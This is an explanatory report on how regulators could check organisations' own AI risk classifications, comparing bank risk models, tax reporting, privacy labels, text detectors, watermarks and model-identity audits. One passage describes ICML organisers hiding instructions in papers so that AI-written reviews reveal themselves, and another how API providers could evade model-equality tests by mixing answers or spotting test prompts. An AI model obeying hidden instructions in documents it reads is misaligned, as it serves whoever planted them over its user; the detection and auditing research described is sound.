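IRS officials told GAO that they don't know whether the adjustment is too large or too small. If every examiner misses the same trick, comparing examiners can't reveal it. In one trial, the IRS gave returns from people with very high incomes to both its usual examiners and specialists in wealthy taxpayers, and the two groups generally found different problems. An AI authority could do the same with a few files to learn what its inspectors tend to miss.

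### Could AI have its own third-party reports?

An AI vendor's customer list would be the nearest equivalent of an employer's wage report. If a software firm reported selling its CV-ranking program to a supermarket chain, the chain could hardly claim to the authority that it used no AI in hiring. Lawmakers can require such reports where none exist. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office recommended more third-party reporting of virtual currency transactions, and Congress later passed a law requiring it.

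A vendor's report of AI use would be less informative than an employer's report of wages. Wages are a single amount, so a computer can compare two reports of them. A vendor knows it sold a program to a supermarket, but may not know whether the supermarket uses it to rank job applicants or search old files.

The two reporters also have different interests. An employer has a reason to report wages in full, because wages reduce its taxable profit. But the software firm and the supermarket can both save money by calling the program a filing tool. A second report adds little when both parties benefit from the same false answer, so an authority would learn more from someone with nothing to gain from a low-risk classification.

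### How a bank's own estimate sets its duties

Banking is the closest parallel to self-classified AI risk. Large banks may estimate how risky their own loans are, and a lower estimate reduces the capital the regulator requires them to hold.

The requirement concerns capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Owners' money is expensive, so banks generally prefer to use less of it. Under the international standards known as the Basel rules, a bank that uses its own models works out the capital for a loan to a company in four steps:

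1. The bank estimates the probability that the company will default within a year.
2. A formula in the rules converts that probability into a risk weight.
3. The bank multiplies the loan by the risk weight.
4. It has to fund at least 8% of the result with capital.

Under the simpler standard approach, the bank skips the first two steps and uses a fixed weight. In the version that Germany applied from 2007, the weight was 100% for an unsecured loan to a company without a credit rating. The table shows the effect on an unsecured €100 loan, using figures from *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021).

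| Bank's estimate of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 65% | €5.19 |
| 0.49% | 73% | €5.85 |
| 0.54% | 76% | €6.09 |
| None (standard approach) | 100% | €8.00 |

With €1 million of capital, a bank can lend about €19.3 million at an estimate of 0.38%, but only €16.4 million at an estimate of 0.54%. The estimates differ by just 0.16 percentage points, and no outsider could say which is right for a particular company.

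### The same company, rated twice

Behn and colleagues used Germany's gradual introduction of the system to test whether banks skew their estimates. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in their data, mostly the largest, chose to use their own models. Supervisors had to approve the models for each group of loans separately, which took years. In the meantime, a bank's estimates determined the capital requirement for some of its loans but not for others.

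Estimates of the same company's default risk in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when a bank's capital requirement depended on them. Two banks lending to the same company should arrive at roughly the same estimate, because it describes the borrower and does not depend on the terms of a particular loan.

The researchers also compared the banks' estimates with actual defaults. In every year from 2008 to 2012, the loans whose capital requirements depended on the estimates defaulted more often than the banks had predicted. For the other loans, the predicted default rates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The same 45 banks could evidently produce sound estimates, and did so when a low estimate didn't reduce the capital they had to hold.

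The banks also seem to have known which loans were riskier. They charged an average of 8.8% interest on the loans with the optimistic estimates and 7.9% on the others. This evidence is a little weaker because the researchers had to infer the interest rates and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

The next table divides the loans under the banks' own models into four equal groups, according to the risk that the banks reported.

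| Reported probability of default | Actual defaults compared with reported | Capital per €100, as reported | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual defaults would have raised the banks' required capital for these unsecured amounts by about €34.7 billion, or 76%. Most of the increase comes from the loans the banks had rated safest, where slightly lowering the default estimate reduces required capital the most. Behn and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the incentive influenced the banks' estimates.

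Honest errors could produce part of this pattern, because sorting loans by reported risk puts loans that a bank accidentally underrated into the lowest group. A second test avoids this problem by comparing banks that lent to the same company in the same year. Banks with little spare capital reported lower risk than banks with plenty, and the group with the most capital showed no underestimation.

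### Underestimating risk without lying

Behn and colleagues write that their paper is not about outright fraud. When a bank moved an existing borrower to the new system, its estimate of the borrower's default risk did not change significantly. But banks underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, on loans granted in the year after the reform than on loans granted in the year before it.

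One possible explanation is that bankers stopped recording bad news that was hard to measure. A loan officer who has doubts about a company's managers can leave those doubts out of the file, which makes the company look safer even if every number in the file is true. Economists use the term Goodhart's law for the general problem that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for its value.

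This kind of underestimation is somewhere between honest error and deliberate under-classification. An AI provider can similarly underestimate a product's risk by never asking customers what they use it for. Its file would contain no false statement, and an inspector would find no incriminating email.

Official approval did not stop banks from underestimating risk either. Before supervisors approved a model, a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. It then had to check the model against real defaults every year. Supervisors approved the method, but bank staff still supplied the information that went into it. Banks also underestimated risk much more under the version of the rules that let them estimate more of the numbers themselves. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a provider doesn't need approval even for its method.

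Banks underestimated risk less for the German companies that had ratings from outside agencies. Supervisors could compare a bank's estimate with the agency's, much as a tax office compares a return with an employer's report. Only 0.1% of the companies had such a rating, so this is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the results on tax.

### Disagreement among American banks

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 banks' risk estimates for the same loans between 2010 and 2013, without waiting for defaults. They used syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one borrower, because US regulators collect the risk estimates of the large banks in each syndicate. The middle estimate for each loan was their benchmark.

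Banks with less capital reported lower risk. The gap in reported risk between low-capital and high-capital banks was as large as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third. The gap was greater for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less.

Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates even after controlling for lasting differences between banks, such as a tendency toward optimism. These banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on their loans less well. Optimism alone should have lowered the estimates without making them less informative.

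Much of the disagreement between banks' risk estimates is probably innocent, however. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) also compared estimates for syndicated loans, this time from nine large US banks. The estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks set default probabilities consistently higher or lower than the others'. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) links disagreement partly to the use of different credit models and partly to banks' incentives and private information.

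A single low estimate is therefore poor evidence of under-reporting, and so is a single low AI risk classification when lawyers disagree about the category. The evidence is stronger when an organisation's answers are nearly always lower than others' answers to the same question, particularly if it gains more from a low answer.

AI authorities could make the same comparison when many organisations use one product. If 40 retailers use the same recruitment software and 37 report that it ranks applicants, an inspector should visit the other three first, although they may simply have switched the ranking off. The comparison is easier in banking, because a company's chance of default is the same whichever bank lends to it.

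### Correcting the models and limiting the gain

European supervisors eventually checked the banks' models on a large scale. The European Central Bank, which supervises eurozone banks, reported more than 5,000 problems that banks had to fix (ECB 2021). It said the review raised the risk-weighted value of the assets covered by the models it investigated by about €275 billion, or 12%. At a capital requirement of 8%, banks would need about €22 billion more capital.

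The corrections don't show how many errors were deliberate, but they suggest that the banks tended to underestimate risk. If the banks had been equally likely to err in either direction, the corrections would have come closer to cancelling out. Another possible explanation is that supervisors made the models more cautious than accuracy required. The review was the largest project the ECB had ever undertaken, and an AI authority could not give every provider this much attention.

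A cheaper remedy is to limit how much a bank can reduce its required capital by giving a low estimate of its own risk. The latest Basel rules do this with an output floor, which stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. The EU is phasing the floor in, starting at 50% in 2025 and due to reach 72.5% in 2030.

Suppose the standard approach gives a bank risk-weighted assets of €1 billion and its own models give €500 million. With the full floor, the bank has to use €725 million, so it needs €58 million of capital instead of €40 million. Reducing its own estimate further to €400 million would not lower that requirement.

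Even with the floor, a bank can understate its risk. If an honest calculation would give €900 million, the bank can report €725 million and hold €14 million less capital. The floor also makes a bank with very safe loans hold more capital than their risk requires.

The full floor might not have stopped much of the German underestimation. Loans under the banks' own models had an average risk weight of 49%, and the same banks' loans under the standard approach averaged 61.6%. If the modelled loans had also averaged 61.6% under the standard approach, the floor would have been about 44.7%, below the 49% the banks were already using. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different loans, the floor applies to a bank's total, and the standard approach has changed since.

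The AI Act's rules on profiling and registration work a little like the output floor in banking, which a bank can't avoid by classifying a loan as something else. But a provider can avoid both of the Act's rules by deciding that its product is not on the high-risk list.

### Why loans are easier to check than classifications

Banks record which loans default. If a bank gives each of 10,000 companies a 0.1% chance of defaulting within a year, about ten should default. If 90 do, the supervisor knows something is wrong without inspecting any individual estimate.

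Few uses of AI produce such a record. When the ranking program wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant takes another job, and neither the applicant nor the supermarket learns that the rejection was a mistake. Even a documented harm may not show that a system was misclassified, because the AI Act's categories depend on what a system is for, not on how many people it has hurt.

Regulators can create part of the missing record by having the supermarket interview a small random sample of the applicants whom the program ranked low, without telling the interviewers the scores. If these applicants were as good as the highly ranked ones, the program would be sorting people without benefit. The interviews would also show how strongly the program's scores affected who got an interview. This would take the supermarket some time, and it would work only for systems the regulator already knew about.

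### Products that their makers certify

The EU also lets the makers of many goods certify their own products. A toy maker that follows the official European standards can assess the toy, sign a declaration that it meets the rules and put the CE mark on it, without involving an outside body. The makers of most medical devices in class I, the lowest-risk class, do the same. That class includes wheelchairs and ordinary bandages.

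Medical device makers classify their products by intended purpose before certifying them, as AI providers do. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher and needs an outside assessment. The maker of a heart-rate app can avoid this assessment by presenting the app as a fitness diary, which may not count as a medical device. An AI provider has the same incentive to sell a ranking program as a filing tool.

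Physical products are easier to inspect because an inspector can buy a toy in a shop and measure the lead in its paint without the maker's help. How inspectors choose the toys determines what the results mean. In an invented example, 5% of the 10,000 toys on the market are unsafe. Inspectors who follow complaints and test 200 suspicious toys might find that 80 of them, or 40%, are unsafe. If they tested 200 toys at random instead, they would find about ten unsafe ones.

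The targeted inspection removes far more dangerous toys, but its 40% figure overstates the share of unsafe toys on the market by a factor of eight. The random inspection gives a fair estimate of that share but removes few dangerous toys. An authority with enough staff should do some of each, as the IRS does when it audits a random sample for research alongside its ordinary enforcement. New York City's check of 32 employers under its hiring law was neither random nor aimed at likely offenders.

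Product testing works well for AI that performs a safety function, such as the controller of a gas boiler. Lead paint is equally poisonous in every home, but the risk category of some software depends on who uses it and for what, so product testing is a poor fit for that software.

### Privacy labels in app stores

Since December 2020, Apple has asked developers to declare what data their apps collect, and Google introduced a similar form for Android in 2022. The stores show the developers' answers as privacy labels, which users see before they install an app.

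An app's developer also doesn't fully control the evidence of what the app does. A researcher can install the app on a test phone, record what it sends over the internet and compare the traffic with the label. If the label declares no data collection but the app sends the phone's location to an advertising company, the researcher has reason to question the label.

Such a mismatch doesn't always make the label false. Apple counts data as collected only if the developer or its partners can keep it longer than they need to answer the immediate request. A weather app can therefore send a location to a server, receive a forecast and delete the location without declaring it. The researcher can see the location leave the phone but not whether it is later deleted. A test that finds no mismatch is also inconclusive, because the app may send other data only after the user makes a purchase or opens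 a particular screen.

Developers can get their own labels wrong without knowing it. Many build their apps with ready-made components for advertising or crash reports, and these components can collect data the developer never asked for. The supermarket has the same difficulty when a vendor adds AI to software it already uses. Both could learn what is inside the product from an accurate list provided by the supplier, but not from a penalty.

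The comparison with AI holds best for the first declaration, that an organisation uses AI at all. If a supermarket denies using AI, its traffic to an AI company's servers can be evidence that it does. Traffic is much less useful for checking the second declaration, how risky that use is, because requests to rewrite a newsletter and to choose between two applicants can go to the same server. An outsider who can't read the encrypted contents sees the same connection in both cases.

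## Finding AI that nobody declared

An outsider who can't read an organisation's encrypted traffic can still look for its AI in its contracts, job adverts, software, decisions and published text. Documents are usually better evidence of what a system is for, while technical traces are usually better evidence that it is running. Both can wrongly suggest that an organisation uses AI.

### Paper traces

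To use a CV-ranking program, the supermarket chain from the earlier examples has to buy it, train recruiters to use it and process applicants' personal data. The contract names the product, a job advert may list experience with it among the skills sought, and the privacy notice should describe what happens to the data. The vendor may also list the chain as a customer on its website.

Public bodies leave the most records. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How is government using big data?* (2019) describes a six-month search for the data systems the UK government was buying, using transparency data, official websites and dozens of freedom of information requests. For *Outsourced & Automated* (2023), the US privacy group EPIC spent more than two years researching state AI contracts, using public-records requests.

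Canada built the early version of its federal AI register in a similar way, from existing sources. According to *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), these included impact assessments, access to information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and lists of personal data holdings. This spares departments another form, but the register would still leave out any system that nobody had written about.

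A contract proves that someone bought a product, but not that they use it. California's technology department, for example, knew of contracts but not what agencies did with the products. A vendor may also exaggerate on its website, and a job advert may describe a plan that the company later dropped. Records can also lack the vendor's name. In the US federal inventory, agencies filled in the vendor field for only 115 of 445 high-impact uses, according to *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, and some of those entries are placeholders such as "Not available". Where the field is blank, agencies may have built some of the systems themselves.

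Information requests also cover only some organisations. The Scottish Government's *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* answers a request about AI systems, contracts and risk assessments, but only for the core departments. A private supermarket doesn't have to answer such requests.

Data-protection assessments can be more revealing. EU law requires an organisation to write one before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, as scoring job applicants often does. The writer may have been thinking about privacy rather than AI categories, and so may have described the scoring fairly openly. Organisations rarely have to publish these assessments, but a data protection authority can demand them.

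Comparing two documents by the same organisation takes little effort, and a computer can do much of the work. *PrivPRISM* (2026) compared the privacy policies of about 10,000 popular Android apps with the data practices their developers had declared to Google. It found possible discrepancies for 53% of games and 61% of other apps. A mismatch means that at least one document probably needs correcting, but it doesn't show which one or whether the developer meant to mislead anyone.

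### Software traces

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, including third-party ones. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to include such a list in their technical documentation, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre notes. If a recruitment program contains a machine-learning library, an inspector has a reason to ask what the library does.

Ordinary component lists do not fully capture AI systems, as *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) points out. An AI bill of materials adds information such as the system's models and datasets. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has agreed on voluntary minimum contents for one, including the models in the system, the outside services it calls and its "intended application area". Whoever writes the list states the application area, so that entry is still self-declared.

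Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a tool to generate AI bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. The documents had all the required basic fields but often lacked information on limitations and responsible use, because the tool could only collect what the publishers had written. An official who checked only for the required fields would have approved them all.

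Investigators can also examine the code. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes a dataset of the libraries and pre-trained models used in 55,997 software projects. If the source code is secret, some tools can identify components in the finished program from leftover text and metadata, according to *TAIBOM* (2025). But a program may contain a library that it never uses. A program with no AI library may still depend on AI, because it can send a CV to a model on somebody else's server with an ordinary internet request.

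An investigator can look for requests to outside AI services in a program's traffic. *What's On Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 mental health and coaching apps, many built around a chatbot. Fourteen privacy policies mentioned outside AI services, but only five named the provider. The policies of three apps whose main feature was a chatbot mentioned no outside AI. Those policies could still be accurate, since a company can run its own model.

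The researchers could fully use 20 of the apps and decrypted the traffic of eight. They typed a marker phrase into the chat to see where it went. In all five apps where they could trace the phrase, it went to the app maker's own server, and they could not tell whether the server then passed it to an AI company. However, an app called Rocky sent its coaching messages straight from the phone to Amazon's speech generator, though its policy did not mention Amazon.

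Another app, Rosebud, downloaded a list of models that included Google's Gemma, but its policy named only three other AI companies. This may not be an omission, because Google lets others run Gemma on their own computers, so Rosebud may send Google nothing. Georgiou and colleagues warn against treating such gaps as evidence of deliberate misconduct, because developers often reuse standard wording or components they have not checked.

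### Behavioural traces

A tester can also learn from an organisation's decisions. In a matched-pair test, the tester sends an employer many pairs of job applications, and the two applications in each pair differ in only one respect, such as a gap in employment. Suppose the supermarket receives 200 pairs and invites 60 of the applicants without a gap to an interview, but only 30 of those with a gap. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the gap evidently makes an interview less likely.

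The matched-pair test can't show what caused the difference, which could come from a recruiter who distrusts employment gaps, a manually entered rule or an AI ranking. The test is therefore much better at finding unfair treatment than at finding AI.

The speed and consistency of the answers can help a little in detecting undeclared AI. A rejection sent two minutes after someone applies at three in the morning probably came from software, but the software may only have checked for a forklift licence. If an employer sends all its letters on Friday afternoon, nobody can tell from the timing whether AI wrote the shortlist on Monday.

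If outsiders can put questions to a system, they may be able to identify the model behind it by its fingerprint, which *AdaptPrint* (2026) defines as a signature that distinguishes one model from others. One method in *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) sends the system knowledge questions, safety-related requests and text in mixed languages, and compares the replies with those of known models. This method suits a customer-service chatbot but is harder to use on a hiring tool that only accepts CVs.

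*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that fingerprinting a model from its answers alone is less reliable than examining its internals, because the answers vary between attempts. Good results can also disappear on new cases. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested a method that relies on how many pieces a service divides a text into before processing it. The method was perfect on the cases used to build it, but on new ones it could assess only half of the pairs of systems, and among those it recognised only half of the pairs from the same model family.

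### How often text detectors are wrong

Text detectors look for patterns that are more common in AI writing than in human writing. To measure how often a detector wrongly flags human writing as AI, researchers need text that people certainly wrote. The easiest source is text from before capable language models existed.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared general-purpose AI models with Pangram, the commercial detector from the newspaper study, on about 36,000 documents. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and its competitor GPTZero on research abstracts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ran two free detectors on 1.3 million English web pages from before 2022.

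| Study and detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Fully AI-written text caught |
|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues: Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 97% |
| Desai and colleagues: Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 (0.01%) | 97% |
| Karr and colleagues: Pangram 3.2 | 0 of 306 | 97% |
| Karr and colleagues: GPTZero | 0 of 306 | 84% |
| Visokay and colleagues: Open Pangram | 4.5% | 72% |
| Visokay and colleagues: Binoculars | 3.0% | 73% |

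The best detectors are now very good on clean text written entirely by a human or entirely by AI. (One of Desai's co-authors works for the company that makes Pangram.) But a detector that made no errors on 306 abstracts could still have a true error rate of about 1%. Ordinary web pages are also messier than benchmark text. The free version of Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5% of older pages that mixed English with another language, which would be a serious problem for an authority in a multilingual country.

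Nobody knows how many flags on recent text are mistakes. The models in Desai and colleagues' study flagged 0.5% to 5% of recent news articles that Pangram classified as human-written. In Karr and colleagues' study, Pangram flagged 15% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 9%. Pangram's rate was 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Theologians may use more AI, or they may write in a style that Pangram misclassifies as AI-generated.

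A detector can also correctly flag AI-edited text and still lead to a false accusation. Karr and colleagues had an AI model improve the wording of abstracts written by humans. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results and GPTZero 38% to 49%, depending on the period. If a rule forbids only AI-generated ideas, many of the people flagged would have obeyed it. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) found in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* that detectors often work well for one definition of AI text but not for others. An authority therefore has to decide which uses of AI it wants to find before it chooses a detector.

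Detectors also miss people who try to evade them. When Karr and colleagues ran AI-written abstracts through commercial rewriting software, the two detectors caught fewer than 4% of them. An honest author who asks AI to tidy a paragraph can be more likely to be flagged than someone who sets out to deceive.

### What a flag is worth

If a detector catches 90% of AI items and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the chance that a given flag is right still depends on how common AI is among the items checked.

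If 100 of 1,000 items are AI, the detector correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900, so 90 of the 99 flags are right, or 91%. If only 10 of the 1,000 items are AI, it correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 990. Only 9 of about 19 flags are right, even though the detector's error rates haven't changed.

The next table repeats the calculation with measured rates. The third row counts an item only if both free detectors flag it.

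| Detector | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right if 10% is AI | Flags that are right if 1% is AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 1% | 91% | 48% |
| Open Pangram | 72% | 4.5% | 64% | 14% |
| Open Pangram and Binoculars together | 58% | 0.3% | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97% | 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% |

Requiring two detectors to agree greatly reduces mistaken flags because the detectors' errors on human text were almost unrelated, but it also misses more AI text. The result for Gemini 4 Carbon depends heavily on its very low error rate on human text. It flagged 0.5% of the new news articles. If all those flags were mistakes and the articles were typical of what an authority would check, only about 66% of its flags would be right when 1% of items are AI-generated.

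Checking many documents from one organisation also raises the chance of a false flag. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human documents and its errors are independent, an organisation that submits 100 human documents has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. An authority should therefore not open a case because of a single flag among many documents.

A detector that is too unreliable to justify accusing anyone can still help estimate how common AI use is. The authority subtracts the false-flag rate from the share of items flagged, then divides the result by the catch rate minus the false-flag rate. In the example with 19 flags in 1,000 items, that gives (1.9% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or about 1%, which matches the true share. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction to estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

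### Watermarks, metadata and planted instructions

AI text is easier to detect if it carries a watermark, which is added by slightly changing how the model chooses its words. In a simple version, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model chooses more often from one half. A person writing 200 words without knowing the key would choose about 100 from the favored halves, and would choose 140 or more by chance less than once in ten million texts.

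Only someone with the key, or with a checking tool from the developer, can detect this watermark. A text without it may come from a person, from a model that adds no watermark or from a watermarked text that somebody has edited. Provenance metadata, which is attached to a file and records how it was made, has a similar weakness. A valid record is good evidence of a file's origin, but files often lose their metadata when people copy or upload them, so a missing record is weak evidence that a person made the file.

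*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of ICML, a machine-learning conference, marked reviews written with AI. They hid an instruction in each submitted paper that people would not see but an AI model would read. The instruction was to include two phrases, picked at random from a list of 170,000, in the review. The organisers acted only against reviewers who had explicitly agreed to use no AI.

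The organisers caught 506 of those reviewers, who had written 795 reviews, about 1% of the conference's total. They calculated a 0.0001 probability of wrongly flagging even one review, and a person checked every case. Avoiding false accusations mattered because the organisers rejected 497 papers as a penalty. In earlier trials, most models had followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. But the organisers expected to catch mainly careless use, so 506 is a minimum.

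An ordinary detector found much more rule-breaking in university admissions. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. Applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI, but in the 2025 cycle 56% submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified as mainly AI-written. GPTZero flagged almost none from the three cycles before ChatGPT, so false alarms can't explain much of the 56%.

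Some of these applicants may not have lied. GPTZero labels text as AI even when a person wrote it and AI only rewrote it, and some applicants may have thought the statement allowed such help. The programme didn't screen essays with a detector, so it relied on its own readers. When asked to judge essays, those readers would have picked the AI essay out of a pair about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. As with the AACR's disclosure rule, requiring a declaration evidently didn't reveal all AI use.

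### When the organisation doesn't know

Some AI is hard to find because the organisation using it has never noticed it. When a vendor adds ranking to its recruitment software, a supermarket using the software may see only a new button marked "best match". Public bodies also may not know what is inside the AI they have declared. Gizmodo reported that, in the 2024 US inventories, agencies lacked the source code for more than 100 algorithms that could affect people's safety or rights.

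An outsider may know more than the buyer in such a case. Vendors advertise new features, so an authority can read the release notes of a popular recruitment program and ask all the program's customers whether they use the ranking feature. Some will have switched it off, but the others will learn that they have AI use to declare.

Staff can also bring in AI on their own. A head office may truthfully report that it has bought no AI for hiring while one of its recruiters pastes CVs into a personal chatbot account. Surveys suggest that unapproved use is common, though they ask about it in different ways:

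- Fortune (2025) reported an MIT study in which 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to language models, but employees in over 90% regularly used personal AI tools for work. The study drew on interviews with 52 organisations and answers from 153 senior leaders.
- In a survey of 6,000 employees of large organisations, reported in HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, up to a third used AI without oversight from the IT department.
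- In research by PagerDuty, a software company, 66% of office workers had used AI tools that they thought their employer did not permit, according to TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*.
- Of 1,003 employed Americans in a Cybernews survey, 59% used tools that their employer had not approved, MarketingProfs reported. But 57% said that their direct manager knew about it and supported it.

Technology companies paid for several of these surveys and may benefit from alarming results. None of the figures shows how many employees used AI for anything high-risk, and most of this use is probably drafting and summarising. But the Cybernews result suggests that direct managers often know about AI use that the rest of the organisation does not, so a compliance officer who asks only the IT department will miss it.

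Some employees use unapproved AI without trying to hide it. About 14% of the employees in Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* didn't know whether their employer had approved the tools they used. A clear list of approved tools would help them, but it would do less for the people in the PagerDuty research who already thought their tools were forbidden. Some of those people used personal devices to hide their AI use. Monitoring the office network won't reveal AI use on a private phone, but an anonymous staff survey might. Providing an approved tool that does the job would also remove one reason for hiding.

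### Human signatures and fixed rules

When a recruiter signs off on an AI score, the rejection letter carries the recruiter's name and looks like any other human decision. In the EU, applicants can ask an employer for the personal data it holds about them, which may include the score. The score would show that the employer had scored them, but not whether the recruiter read the score, agreed with it or ignored it. Finding that out requires internal records or a former recruiter who is willing to talk.

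Systems on the border between fixed rules and AI are even harder to identify from outside. Suppose a program gives applicants two points for each year of experience and three for a relevant qualification. The program probably isn't AI under the EU's definition if a manager chose those numbers, but it may well be if software learned them from past hiring decisions. Any given applicant would get the same score from both versions, so an outsider couldn't tell them apart by submitting test applications.

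The finished program may not help either, because it needs only the two numbers. The software that calculated them may have run once, years ago, on a consultant's laptop. An investigator has to find out where the numbers came from, perhaps by checking the consultant's invoice or a project report. The current staff may not know. California's register avoids part of this problem because its definition covers simple statistical scores as well as AI.

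### Finding AI without finding its purpose

Even a perfect detector would not determine a system's risk class, because very different uses can leave the same network traffic and other traces.

| What an investigator finds | A use that would be high-risk | A use that probably would not |
|---|---|---|
| A machine-learning library in the personnel software | The software ranks CVs | The software finds duplicate files |
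| A rejection letter that AI wrote | AI chose whom to reject | A recruiter chose, and AI only worded the letter |
| A contract for a recruitment platform with AI features | The employer uses the ranking | The employer uses only the interview calendar |

A trace is still useful because it lets an authority ask about a particular product rather than whether the organisation uses AI. The supermarket can answer the general question with an honest but uninformed "no". That would be harder if an inspector showed it an invoice and asked what the recruitment team did with the product.

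Evidence of a system's purpose usually comes from the people who use it or from their organisation's instructions. A memo instructing recruiters to interview the 20 highest-scoring applicants would be better evidence of the program's risk class than any fingerprint, even if the memo never mentioned AI.

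## Proving which model is running and how it is used

An organisation that declares that it uses an AI system can help outsiders verify the declaration, for example by opening its records or giving a tester access. Several methods are available, but each covers only part of a typical declaration.

Take a lender that tells a regulator that its AI model only sorts loan applications and that its staff make the decisions. The regulator would need to check five claims:

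1. The lender runs the model it named.
2. It runs the version it documented and tested.
3. The model receives the information the lender described, such as income and debts, and nothing else.
4. The model's output only puts applications in order.
5. Staff consider each application and decide it themselves.

Technical checks can help a lot in confirming the model, its version and its inputs, but whether the claims about sorting and deciding are true depends on what happens in the lender's office.

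### Testing which model answers

Many organisations rent access to another company's model over the internet. These organisations may unknowingly declare the wrong model, because the provider can save money by secretly serving a smaller model or a quantised one, which stores its numbers less precisely.

An auditor can't settle this by comparing single answers, since a language model usually words its answer differently each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a statistical test instead:

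1. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model.
2. A program compares the answers in pairs and counts the positions at which both texts are the same.
3. If answers from the same source match each other clearly more often than answers from different sources do, the two models probably differ.
4. The program works out how large a gap would arise by chance between two samples from one model, and flags the service if the real gap is larger than nearly all of those.

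With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting that someone had quantised or watermarked a model. It almost always detected a completely different model, but some swaps within the Llama family only about three quarters of the time.

In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1. A flag does not prove cheating, because a provider may have set something up wrongly, but a few services were as far from the published model as an unrelated model would have been. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers. Its services passed every test, and the researchers did not share the results with any provider before publication.)

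The tests have since become cheaper. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked models to make simple choices, such as picking a number from a list. Each model gives some answers more often than others, and these differ between models. Five questions, asked 50 times each, gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time for the four models they studied most closely, and each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. The auditor must first collect 5,000 answers from a trusted source, which cost less than a dollar per model, but can reuse them.

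A provider that expects a test can defeat it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a quantised model with answers from the real one. When 20% came from the quantised model, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the mixture about as rarely as it would flag an honest service. A provider can also recognise likely test questions and send only those to the real model.

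False alarms are also possible. Miao and colleagues found that changing a model's settings could trigger a flag even though the model was the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, warns that passing a test does not prove that the seller serves the model faithfully. These tests are ready to use now, mainly as a cheap way to decide which services to examine more closely.

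They also depend on a trusted copy of the model. If the lender built its own model, outsiders have no copy unless the lender deposits one with the auditor. With that copy, the auditor could rerun some old applications and compare the scores exactly, because a simple scoring model should give the same application the same score every time. Exact comparison is much less reliable for language models. Cai and colleagues switched off the random choice of words and sent 100 questions to several services, and the answers never fully matched those from their own copies of the models.

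### A chip that signs for its software

Hardware attestation gives much stronger evidence about the model and its version, provided the operator runs it on suitable chips. It works in four steps:

1. The operator loads the software into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine that the machine's other software cannot read or change.
2. As the software loads, the hardware calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the original.
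3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that the auditor can trace back to the manufacturer.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the declared software.

The result shows that a genuine chip loaded particular software. It also identifies the model if the fingerprint includes the model's weights (its parameters). *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using this to link a deployed model to an audited one. A carmaker could then show a court which model was driving at the time of an accident. The same check would also detect when a company had deployed the wrong version by mistake.

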